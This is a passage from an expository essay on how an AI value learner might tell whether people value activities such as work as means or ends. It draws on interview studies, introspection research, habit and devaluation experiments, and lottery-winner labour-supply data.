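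Language models can now conduct these interviews, though they tend to stop too early. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) tested four models on complaints about software. A script supplied the interviewee's answers, so only the quality of the questions varied. The script repeated an unhelpful answer if a question was generic and moved on only when a question built on what had come before. Of 216 interviews, 99.1% reached something the system accepted as an end point, but only 81.0% reached the script's final answer. When an interview failed, it was usually because the interviewer accepted an intermediate reason as the last one.

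Asking for one cause after another reached the final answer in 72% of interviews. Asking first for a feature, then for its effect on the user, and then for the requirement behind it did so in 89%. These final answers were software requirements, which are very different from what someone wants out of life, and real people may be easier or harder to question than a script. Still, an interviewer that stopped early with Dana would record a means as an end in an interview that looked complete.

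In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic put a similar question to real people in a much larger project. Its model Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, asking what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that many people who first mentioned productivity turned out to want a better life outside work. One office worker in Colombia valued being more efficient because it had left time to cook with their mother. Even so, the largest group, 19%, most wanted to do better work, compared with 11% who most wanted free time and 10% financial independence.

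The participants already used Claude and chose to take part, and Claude also sorted their answers into categories. The follow-up question asked what a wish would make possible, which implies that the wish is a means, so someone who loves doing good work for its own sake will probably still name something it leads to. An interviewer looking for terminal values has to make it easy to answer "nothing, I just like it."

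The conversation may also change what people want, at least for a while. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who talked through a dilemma with a language model temporarily gave more priority to values concerned with their own interests, as opposed to their relations with others, even though the model's instructions named no values and told it not to advocate any. If a learner interviewed Dana about her job and acted on her answers that afternoon, it might be acting on priorities that the interview had temporarily changed.

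### Why the answers may be wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences they thought they saw. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people asked for a reason often work out what would plausibly cause such a choice. If so, Dana might say she works for the rent because she knows that people generally do.

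The experiment is weaker evidence about ends than it first appears. Position affected which stockings people chose, but nobody wanted a pair because it was on the right, so people who didn't mention position were not mistaken about what they wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal in this case. A learner should worry more that people gave reasons that could not have been true, since the pairs were identical.

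Experiments on choice blindness lead people to give false reasons more directly. In the original study, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had picked it. They objected only 13% of the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with the kind of comparison engineers use to train language models. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI replies, and Wu swapped 200 of their choices before asking for reasons. They objected to only 9% of the swaps. One person had picked a reply about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. When shown the other reply as their choice, they called it "specific and accurate" because of a statement that their original choice did not contain.

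Some of these people probably noticed the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured the pupils of people who were choosing between pictures. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything. The paper concludes that people often detect the swap but hesitate to report it. This suggests that people know their own choices better than their answers imply, but someone who politely defends a choice they know they didn't make still gives a learner a false reason. Nobody will normally swap Dana's choices, though, and she knows her job far better than anyone knows a pair of unfamiliar pictures. Wu's 91% shows how easily people can produce a reason, but it is weak evidence of how often their ordinary reasons are false.

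People also prefer some motives to others. Hume thought that people often hide their main motive from themselves when it is mixed with more flattering ones. In his example, a man who has lost a friend and patron tells himself that his grief is entirely generous. Dana may similarly believe that she works for her clients' sake when she mostly needs the money.

People who know why they want something may still mispredict how they would feel without it. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors expected to be considerably happier in the years after getting tenure than after being refused it, but among people whose cases had already been decided, those who got tenure were not reliably happier than those who didn't. Later critics, including the psychologist Linda Levine, argued that some such errors come from the wording of the questions, because people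 predict how they will feel about the event but later report how they feel in general. Both problems apply to Dana's forecast of life without a job. She might expect to be miserable and be fine, or look forward to the free time and end up lonely.

### When people do know their reasons

The best recent evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with each option described by nine attributes such as size or traffic noise. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these stated weights with weights they estimated from the choices.

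The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants.

To check whether people had worked out their weights afterwards by remembering what they had chosen, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses. For homes, people's own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films, five times as much. This suggests that Dana can tell a learner things that it could not work out from her behaviour.

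But she may not be one of the accurate ones. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's own ratings of their self-insight didn't predict it. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, which few people do when they take a job.

How much weight someone gives an attribute is a separate question from why they care about it. Someone may correctly report that they chose a flat for its kitchen, but they may want the kitchen because they love cooking or because they can't afford restaurants. Morris and colleagues did not test whether people know which reason applies to them. So the evidence supports trusting people more about what they are looking for than about why.

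### Making the missing need concrete

An interviewer can get around part of this problem by also asking what Dana would do if her reasons for working no longer applied. Suppose she says she works for the rent. The interviewer asks how many days a week she would work if someone had paid it for life. She says three, because her clients would be in a mess without her. The interviewer then asks her to imagine that software also looks after the clients well, and she says one, for the company. If the interviewer adds that her friends are free on weekdays and she still says one, either she likes something about bookkeeping or it has a benefit that neither of them has thought of.

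Each step has to keep the earlier ones in place, because taking away only one benefit at a time can make a means look like an end. Asking for a number of days also helps, because a want that is partly instrumental may shrink without disappearing. Surveys that ask whether people would quit their jobs after winning the lottery remove only the need for income and don't specify what the rest of life would be like.

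Adding detail can also improve the forecast. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 2000 that college football fans predicted less extreme feelings about a coming game if they first described what else they would be doing in the days after it. Dana could describe an ordinary Tuesday in her second year without a job, including who would be around and what she would do after lunch. She could also recall times when she didn't need to cook, such as a fortnight at her sister's when someone else made every meal. Remembering whether she ended up in the kitchen anyway takes less introspection than explaining why she cooks.

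Even inexact answers from her can put rough bounds on the worth of a secure day, which her working days could not. If those bounds are 1 and 2 on the scale used earlier, the learner can predict that she would work on between 27% and 47.5% of days once security was free.

### A model of where values come from

Dana's reasons describe what Dana values now, and that may change when a need is removed. For this reason Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a value learner needs a model of how people come to have their values. A preference ranking doesn't include such a model, so it can't show how values would extend to new circumstances. Sotala's example is American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land. Aircraft then made every flight a possible trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in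 1946. A system given only the landowners' preference for owning all of the air over some of it could not have predicted that they would lose little by the change, because it would also have needed their reasons for wanting the air.

Sotala suggests that the brain groups together situations that have led to rewards, and that people come to value these groupings for their own sake because they carry a good feeling. The rewards might include food, relief from pain, pleasant emotions and perhaps a sense of competence. A system learning a person's values would find out what that person finds rewarding, then map which ideas have taken on good or bad feelings as a result. It would predict what the person would come to value in an unfamiliar future by estimating how rewarding they would find living in it.

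Sotala's account differs from de Font-Reaulx's network on what happens to a want when its original function is removed. In the network, the instrumental part of a want disappears as soon as the person believes that the benefit no longer depends on the thing wanted. In Sotala's account, some things that people first valued for a reward can keep their appeal after the reward is gone, while others lose it. One of the people Anthropic interviewed, who had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years before starting a business with AI, described a change of this kind. Their motive was money at first, but now it was seeing the product work and help people.

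If Sotala is right, Dana could truthfully say that she took up bookkeeping to pay the rent, and even that she still does it for that reason, and then miss it once her rent was covered some other way. But Sotala acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so a learner could not use it to work out whether bookkeeping would keep its appeal for her.

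## How means become ends, and how laboratories test for it

If Dana would miss bookkeeping once her rent was covered, then at some point in thirty years, work she did for money became something she wanted for itself. Philosophers and psychologists have long described such changes, though they disagree about what causes them and whether some of their examples involve a new end at all. Laboratory researchers have studied the narrower question of whether an animal or a person keeps doing something after its reward no longer gives them a reason to.

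### Money, business and the sea

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill used money as an example of a means that becomes an end. Money's worth originally comes only from what it buys, but people associate it so strongly with those things that some come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. If people wanted money only as a means, they should want it less as those other desires fade, so this pattern is good evidence that money has become an end in itself.

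Mill also held that people ultimately want only happiness, so he had to explain how anyone could want money for itself. He answered that money becomes part of the person's happiness rather than a means to it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005) illustrates the distinction with generous people, who take pleasure in the prospect of giving, not in the prospect of getting pleasure. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, thought Mill's answer was a plain contradiction, because someone who wants money in itself wants something other than pleasure. A value learner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view a miser will still want money when he needs to buy nothing more.

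But association can't be the whole explanation. Dana has queued in the supermarket before thousands of good dinners, and she still dislikes queueing. In *Dynamic Psychology*, the psychologist Robert Woodworth (1918) gave a more selective account. He distinguished mechanisms, which are ways of getting something done, from drives, which set the mechanisms going. Even moving a heavy stone can become a contest that the person wants to win. Similarly, a man may enter a line of business purely for the money, but as he masters its problems he becomes interested in them, and that interest then drives his daily work.

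Woodworth thought a mechanism becomes a drive only while it works fairly well but is not yet automatic. People enjoy difficulties they can overcome, and lose interest when a task becomes routine. If that is right, Dana might still want to untangle a client's neglected accounts after she was secure, but she wouldn't want to type in receipts. It is less clear how the theory could apply to money, since owning it takes no skill, so there may be more than one way for a means to become an end.

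Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned such observations into a general principle. Adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. His examples include a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living and, now a wealthy banker, longs for the sea more than ever. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor still hoards after getting rich. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money.

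The psychologist William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected that people walk and dress every day without acquiring any urge to walk or dress. Allport replied, much as Woodworth would have, that a child walks for its own sake only until walking becomes easy, whereas lasting interests such as science or a craft keep their force because nobody ever finishes them. This explains the workman well, but it explains the miser only if a growing hoard counts as an unfinished task.

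Most of Allport's evidence is anecdotal, and the experiments he cites show behavior continuing after its original cause is gone. In one, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making cleaning movements very often, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. In industrial research, workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after it ended. But nothing suggests that the rats wanted clean ears for their own sake, or that the workers had come to like working faster.

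### Another reward that nobody has noticed

A sceptic of functional autonomy will suspect that a different reward has replaced the old one. The banker may miss the company of a crew, or being good at something physical. The miser may feel safer with each coin. The workman may be protecting his reputation.

Behaviourists of the 1930s offered another rival explanation, that cues from past experience set off the motive. For example, an angler who has always fished in fine June weather feels like fishing whenever the weather is right. Allport thought this explanation portrayed people as too passive. People with strong artistic interests, for example, notice and remember more of the art items in a newspaper, so the interest partly determines which cues affect them.

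These explanations make different predictions once the sceptic names the reward. If the banker misses the company, a close group of friends ashore should relieve his longing, and a solo voyage should not appeal. If cues cause the longing, he should feel it near a harbour and forget it in the office. If he has every named reward and still longs for the sea, functional autonomy becomes more plausible. A sceptic can always propose another reward, but the proposal helps only if it leads to another test.

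Sending him back to sea would also help. If his longing persists only because sailing once paid, it should fade as he sails without needing the pay. He can't find this out while he stays at the bank, so his years of longing are weaker evidence than they seem.

If the reward that sustains the banker's longing is the enjoyment of sailing itself, the sceptic and Allport make the same prediction. The banker would still want to sail if he could get every other benefit without it, and the removal test measures only that.

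### When an activity and its goal fuse

More recently, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) proposed that people come to experience an activity as its own end when they stop separating it from its goal. They call this means-ends fusion. It happens by degrees, and more so when the activity and the goal often occur together, when each is linked only to the other, when the two are similar, and when the goal follows quickly.

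The last condition has experimental support. Woolley and Fishbach (2018), in *It's about time*, found that people were more intrinsically motivated to do a task when the bonus for it was immediate than when it was delayed. Fishbach and Woolley describe one of these experiments in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*. People read an excerpt from a book, and those who expected to be paid immediately enjoyed it more than those who expected the money in a month. Immediate payment also made people more likely to continue reading in their free time.

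On this theory, Dana's cooking is more likely than her bookkeeping to have become an end, because dinner follows cooking within the hour, while her pay for bookkeeping arrives at the end of the month.

Adding a second reward for an activity can weaken the link between the activity and its first reward. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. In later free play, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much time drawing as children who had not been promised one. Fishbach and Woolley say this happened because the certificate diluted the connection between drawing and self-expression. They doubt that ordinary wages do the same harm, because people expect to be paid for work.

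In another experiment from their review, children were keen on a booklet that combined reading and colouring. When the researchers took away either activity, the children became less interested in the remaining one. Dana's job has always combined pay with the work itself, so even if she likes the work, she may like it less for a while after AI makes the pay unimportant.

A means can be fused with its end without being valued terminally. Fishbach and Woolley count gamblers as intrinsically motivated because, for gamblers, the thrill of pulling the lever is inseparable from the pursuit of wealth. Yet those gamblers might not pull the lever of a machine that could never pay out. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* (2025) also uses "intrinsic motivation" to mean that a person cannot mentally or temporally separate the benefits of pursuing a goal from the pursuit.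 AI would separate them by providing the benefits without the pursuit, such as a dinner the person didn't have to cook.

Most of these experiments also cover minutes or days. In a longer one, by the economists Dan Acland and Matthew Levy, people who were paid to go to the gym still went more often after the payments ended. Fishbach and Woolley, who cite the experiment, suggest that the participants may have come to enjoy exercise. But Acland and Levy found that much of the effect disappeared after a winter holiday, so it looks more like a routine than a new end.

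### Making the reward worthless

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the outcome devaluation test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets unwanted. They let the rat eat until it is full, or make it ill after eating by giving it lithium chloride.
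3. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses. This time no pellets arrive.

Because of the second and third steps, the rat never gets an unwanted pellet for pressing the lever, so it can't learn from experience that pressing has become pointless. If it presses less than a rat that still wants its pellets, it must be combining its earlier knowledge that pressing produces pellets with its earlier knowledge that they are now bad. Researchers call this pressing goal-directed. If the rat presses just as much, they call the pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of how much the rat wants the food.

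Rats with moderate training pressed less for the devalued food, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, 500 rewarded presses produced this persistence, but 100 did not. This looks like a small-scale version of functional autonomy, but it does not always occur. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, cite a classic study in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. Even after extensive training, the rats worked less for whichever food the researchers had paired with a toxin. They continued to press somewhat, but they may have been checking whether the lever still produced nothing.

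Only one experiment of this kind has clearly worked in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported training 31 participants to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing as before.

de Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra training, and failed every time. Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi's task. In two others, participants learned to avoid electric shocks or a loud noise. The fifth was a "slips-of-action" task, in which researchers tell participants that some rewards have lost their worth and see whether they still respond for them. Extra training never made people less sensitive to the change. The groups were larger than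 Tricomi's, with at least 24 people in each, so it would be hard to blame the failures on small samples alone.

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But in their experiments, most people in both the one-day and three-day groups failed to adjust after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that one day of the task is enough to create habits.

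Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot and might have wanted some for later. Others may have pressed because they thought earning more rewards meant doing better in the experiment, or because they were bored.

The team therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added to a payment of up to €15. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now reduce their payment. Participants would have no reason to stockpile it, and getting hungry again later would make no difference.

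Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 had one day of training and 52 had three. Extra training again produced no extra habit. A statistical analysis sorted 71 participants into a group that clearly adjusted to the announcement and 36 into a group that adjusted less, though most of the 36 still adjusted somewhat. The 71 included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one. Habit theory predicts the opposite. The longer training may have helped people understand the task better.

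Those who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued reward higher, which suggests that some had missed or misunderstood the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the two snack experiments and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen least also changed their behaviour least. The analyses were exploratory. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 and 0.28 for the snacks and 0.32 for the money, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence.

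Eder and Dignath describe a lemonade experiment that supports the same suspicion. People learned to press keys to earn two lemonades, and seeing a symbol paired with one lemonade made them press more for that one. The experimenters then spoiled one lemonade with a bad-tasting additive. When people had to drink what they earned after each block, the spoiled lemonade's symbol stopped increasing their presses. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, the symbol's effect disappeared at first but came back in the second half of the test.

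When an adult keeps working for a reward that seems to have lost its worth, a value learner should therefore look for a remaining purpose or a misunderstanding before concluding that the behavior is a habit. Adults can still act from habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to act fast, and corrected those responses when they had longer to prepare. Three days of pressing keys in a laboratory is also weak evidence about long-standing routines, such as getting up for work for thirty years.

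### Making the reward free

AI abundance would make rewards free, not worthless, so outcome devaluation is the wrong model for it. A closer one is contingency degradation, which weakens the connection between an action and its reward. Psychologists measure the connection as

ΔP = chance of the reward with the action − chance of the reward without it

This is the second factor in the product that gives an activity's instrumental value, while outcome devaluation changes the first.

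| Situation | Reward still wanted? | Chance with the action | Chance without it | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Outcome devaluation, as the subject understands it | No | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Free reward | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reward likelier without the action | Yes | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

AI abundance belongs in the third row, although ideally people would be certain to get the reward whether or not they acted. In 1980, the psychologist Lynn Hammond tested the third-row condition on rats by making the reward as likely after a second without a lever press as after a second with one. The rats soon pressed much less, so pressing had been mostly a means for them.

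Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the version in the last row. In each two-minute block, participants saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second for coins. In the first of three experiments, 50 students trained for 24 blocks with one shape and 6 with another. The rule then changed without warning, and coins became more likely in the seconds when participants didn't press the key.

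Pressing fell from 90% of seconds to 38% for the shape with more training, and from 88% to 36% for the shape with less. The extra training made no difference, and the other two experiments gave the same result. The test therefore failed to detect any habit, as outcome devaluation had also failed to do in most of the human experiments.

People still pressed in more than a third of seconds, even though every press lowered their chance of a coin. When Molinero and colleagues asked how far pressing produced or prevented coins, the answers varied widely. Many participants had probably not worked out the new rule, so their persistence doesn't show that they enjoyed pressing. Someone who pressed every second would get a coin 60% of the time both before and after the change, so they would see no sign that the rule had changed. Similarly, if Dana never takes a month off, she may never find out that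 she would be secure without working.

This version can also miss an end. Each press costs the person 0.3 of a coin on average, so someone who likes pressing but values it at less than that will stop as soon as they understand the rule. With a ΔP of 0, they would keep pressing because they would lose no coins by it. To predict life with AI, researchers need more experiments with people in which ΔP is 0.

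One of the experiments by de Wit and colleagues comes closer to testing what people do when they still want an end but no longer need the means. They taught 74 students to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants that it would get no more shocks. De Wit and colleagues call this devaluation, but the participants presumably disliked shocks as much as before. That wrist was now safe whether or not they pressed. Again, people with longer training were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. In earlier studies with the same task, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed it more often than others after extended training, so this kind of persistence may sometimes be a symptom.

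### Working for food when food is free

Some animals will work for food even when the same food is available free, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Glen Jensen reported it in 1963. He gave 200 rats between 40 and 1,280 rewarded presses of a bar, then added a dish of free pellets to the cage. Rats left the dish to press for pellets, and those that had made more rewarded presses before earned a larger share of their food. Devendra Singh reported in 1970 that children also preferred pressing a lever for marbles to getting them free.

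This is the closest laboratory parallel to Dana cooking while a delivery sits on the doorstep. The animals may like to work, but there are several other possible explanations.

The effect of training in Jensen's experiment suggests that the rats worked for food out of habit. Alternatively, they may have liked what came with the food, such as the click of the dispenser. Steven Osborne's 1977 review of the research emphasised such changes in sights and sounds, and animals work less for their food when free food arrives with similar signals. If so, the rats wanted the click for its own sake rather than the effort.

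Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus argued in 1997 that the animals are gathering information. A food source that an animal doesn't need today may be the only one tomorrow, so it is useful to check that it still works. This would make contrafreeloading a means, and would explain why animals do less of it when they are very hungry, since eating is then more urgent than checking. Dana might keep up with changes in tax law for the same reason, in case her income from AI stopped.

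Contrafreeloading varies by species, and animals generally do less of it when the work gets harder. Mikel Delgado and colleagues reported in 2022 that 17 pet cats offered both a food puzzle and a tray of free food ate more from the tray. Laboratory rats also have little else to do, whereas Dana could spend the day with her sister. The experiments show that animals sometimes keep working for what they can get free, but we can't apply the proportions from caged rats to people's jobs.

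### A habit that persists and an end that persists

A habit and an end can both survive the loss of the reward that created them, so a learner can't distinguish them by persistence alone. Suppose that in the first week of her new income, Dana sits down at her desk at half past eight and turns on the computer before she remembers that she doesn't have to be there. An assistant that mistook this habit for an end and found her more clients would make her life worse.

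Mill already drew this distinction. He argued that the will begins as a product of desire but can become independent of it, so that we "will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". Habit can make us act before we are aware of doing so, or knowingly against what we would prefer on reflection. It can also carry out a purpose we still have, as when a person of settled virtue does the right thing without thinking.

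That third case means that one activity can include both a habit and an end. Eder and Dignath describe a man, Tom, who drinks a beer every day after work. He no longer drinks it for the taste or to get drunk, so the beer is a habit, but it is part of an evening of leisure that he does want. If he switched to tea, he might lose nothing he cared about, but losing the evening would matter to him. Similarly, Dana might want to keep cooking on Sundays without being attached to the same roast.

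Habits depend on their usual setting and on the person not stopping to think. An end should survive a change of setting and lead the person to look for new ways to pursue it. The ex-sailor is a convincing example because he longs for the sea while in a bank, where nothing prompts him to sail. The table sets out what to expect of Dana's bookkeeping once her income is secure, if a single motive keeps it going.

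| What changes | Habit | End | Means to a benefit nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves to another town | Lapses | She looks for accounts to keep there | Depends on whether the benefit exists there |
| Someone asks her to think it over | Weakens or stops | Continues | Continues |
| It takes more effort than before | Soon lapses | Continues, up to a point | Continues, if the benefit is worth the effort |
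| She gets the benefit some other way | Continues for a while | Continues | Stops |

No single row is enough. The first two separate habits from the rest fairly well, but only the last separates an end from a means, and it requires the learner to have guessed the benefit. The table could also misclassify cravings as ends, because a craving can survive a change of setting and make people go to great lengths to satisfy it. Allport quotes a confined alcoholic whose craving returned every three weeks, though he had not had a drink for months. Yet someone with a craving may wish to be rid of it and not regard it as a reason to drink. A learner would have to ask about that, because the behaviour alone could look the same.

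### Ends that change with experience

If means can become ends, a person's reward function can change with experience, but the methods for inferring it from behaviour assume that it is fixed. This mismatch is a problem long before AI removes any need.

Suppose that early in her career Dana works for security, as in reading A. A secure day is worth 2 to her, a day's work is worth −1, and she works on 69% of days. Later she masters the job and stops disliking it, so a day's work is now worth 0. This raises the advantage of working from 0.8 to 1.8, and she now works on 86% of days. A learner that attributed the whole rise to a greater need for security would estimate that a secure day is worth about 3.1 to her and that a day's work is still worth −1. It would then predict that she would work on 27% of days once security was free, but she would actually work on 50%.

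Even a learner that got this right would capture only how she felt on the day the income arrived. If Allport is right, her new attitude to work no longer depends on the pay, and she might go on working half the time for years. If it depends on work continuing to bring security, it may fade once she has security without working, and she would drift back towards 27%. Her first month with the income would look much the same in both cases. Predicting her behaviour after that requires a rule for how her rewards change, and nobody yet has one that is both precise and well tested.

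It also matters whether AI removes the need for an activity before or after a person comes to like it. Dana had to do accounts for years before she liked them, and she might have quit in the first month if she hadn't needed to pay rent. Her ten-year-old niece may never need a job. By supplying the benefits of difficult activities from the start, AI would remove much of the reason people take them up and persist until they become interested. An assistant that watched Dana's generation keep working could therefore draw the right conclusion about what they value, but be wrong to apply it to her niece.

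## What people do when money stops being scarce

Lottery prizes and unconditional monthly payments give people money they did not have to earn. Most of these payments are too small to make work unnecessary, so they remove only part of a job's original function. They are still good evidence because chance decides who gets the money. If people who win a lot go on to work less than people who win a little, the money is the likely reason.

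### Lottery winners in Sweden and the United States

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. People who buy more tickets win more and may also differ in how much they like working, so the team compared only players who had faced the same odds. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets for that draw. In another, people who had won a place on a morning television show drew a ticket from a stack with a known set of prizes.

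More than 90% of the players won less than 10,000 kronor (about $1,400), but nearly 1,500 prizes were worth over a million kronor ($140,000). For each million won, winners earned about 11,000 kronor less a year before tax, or 5.5% of average earnings. About 40% of the drop came from people leaving work, and most of the rest from people working shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry.

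Winners' earnings dropped almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years. This is some evidence against the idea that they kept working mainly out of habit. If they had, their earnings should have kept falling as the habit wore off.

Cesarini and colleagues then used a model of working and saving to estimate the lifetime effect. For each dollar won, a 20-year-old gives up about 17 cents of after-tax earnings before retirement, and a 60-year-old gives up about 4 cents because they have few working years left. The figure for young winners depends heavily on the model, because most of their response comes more than ten years after the win.

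American lottery winners seem to cut their earnings more than Swedish winners do. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to compare 90,731 people who won at least $30,000 with people who won in later years. For every $100 won after tax, households earned $2.30 a year less, compared with $1.30 less in Sweden. Golosov and colleagues also spread each prize over the winner's remaining life as a yearly income, and found that households earned 52 cents less for each dollar of that income.

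An older, widely cited estimate of only 11 cents comes from a survey of Massachusetts lottery winners by the economists Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote. Golosov and colleagues recalculated their own result using the earlier studies' methods to see why the numbers differed so much.

| Earnings given up per dollar of yearly unearned income | US tax records | Sweden | Massachusetts survey |
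|---|---|---|---|
| Household's earnings; prize after tax | 52 cents | 33 cents | |
| Winner's own earnings; prize after tax | 43 cents | 27 cents | |
| Winner's own earnings after tax; prize after tax, spread at 1.5% interest | 41 cents | 14 cents | |
| Winner's own earnings; prize before tax, spread at 10% interest | 13 cents | | 11 cents |

The first two rows spread the prize at 2.5% interest. Nearly all of the gap between the two American studies comes from differences in method. Counting a prize before tax exaggerates the winner's gain, and looking only at the winner leaves out a spouse who also works less. Assuming a high interest rate makes the same prize look like a larger yearly income, so the same cut in earnings looks smaller by comparison.

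The gap between the United States and Sweden remains when the methods match. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that Swedes already have more public insurance against illness and unemployment, so a prize adds less to their security. Whatever the cause, a value learner that used Swedish winners to estimate how much people work for money would be badly wrong about Americans.

The American response also grew with income. The richest quarter of households cut their yearly earnings by $3.10 per $100 won, and the poorest quarter by $1.30. A well-paid person loses more pay for each hour off, so the two groups could have cut their hours by similar amounts. The gap in earnings therefore doesn't by itself show that people care more about free time once they have the things money buys.

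Few of these prizes came close to replacing a salary. The median prize was worth about $44,000 per adult after tax. Spread over the rest of the winner's life, that is $1,900 a year, or roughly 5.5% of the average winner's previous earnings of about $34,500 a year. If a prize this size gave Dana a 5.5% chance of a secure day after a day's rest, then in the model used earlier she would work on 67% of days if she worked for security and 69% if she worked because she enjoyed it, so an observer could not easily tell which motive she had.

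Winners were also about 25% more likely than before to move house in the year after the win, usually to somewhere nearby and often to a less crowded area. Single winners became slightly more likely to marry, and married ones slightly less likely to divorce. Those who stayed in paid work moved to lower-paying firms more often and to higher-paying firms less often. They may have accepted lower pay for more pleasant work, but tax records can't show what the new jobs were like.

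Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players about their well-being 5 to 22 years after the draw. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor. According to a summary by the Swedish Institute for Social Research, these big winners were more satisfied with their lives than the other players, and the difference did not fade with time. They also reported being slightly happier, but that difference could have been due to chance. They were much more satisfied with their finances, and about as satisfied with their health, friends and family. The money therefore benefited winners for many years, and the friendships of those who worked less because of it did not, on average, seem to suffer.

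### What people say they would do, and what winners did

In 1955, the sociologists Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that about 80% of the American working men they asked said they would keep working even if they no longer needed the money. They concluded that a job was more than a way to earn a living. Vecchio (1980), in *The Function and Meaning of Work and the Job*, repeated the study and found that most people still worked partly for other reasons, but that a larger share than in the earlier study worked only for the money.

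The share of Americans who said they would keep working had fallen to about 72% by around 1980, according to the blog post *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011). *Would You Work If You Won the Lottery?* (Highhouse, Zickar and Yankelevich, 2010) extended the series to 2006. The share fell gradually until 1994, and the blog post gives the later figure as 66%. Answers also vary by country. *Expressing a wish to continue or stop working* (Harpaz, 2002) found in two national samples that about 90% of Israeli workers said they would continue.

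Lottery winners seem to do much as these answers predict. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed people in Ohio and Iowa who had won an average of $3.63 million before tax, for *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*. Of the 117 winners in the analysis, 85.5% kept working in some form. Most were still full-time with the same employer, and about a tenth had started a business.

The match is less impressive given the size of the prizes. The survey question usually describes someone who never needs to earn again, but the smallest prize in this group was $23,000. The 100 people who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, so the 17 who stopped must have averaged nearly $10 million. In an earlier study by the sociologist Roy Kaplan, which Arvey and colleagues cite, nearly 80% of people who won a million dollars quit, compared with about a quarter of those who won $50,000.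 But in a later study by Kaplan, only 11% of winners had quit.

Any single percentage is hard to trust because the results vary so widely and few winners answer these surveys. Only 16% of the winners Arvey and colleagues reached returned a questionnaire. Someone proud of having kept a job may be more willing to answer questions about work than someone who quit.

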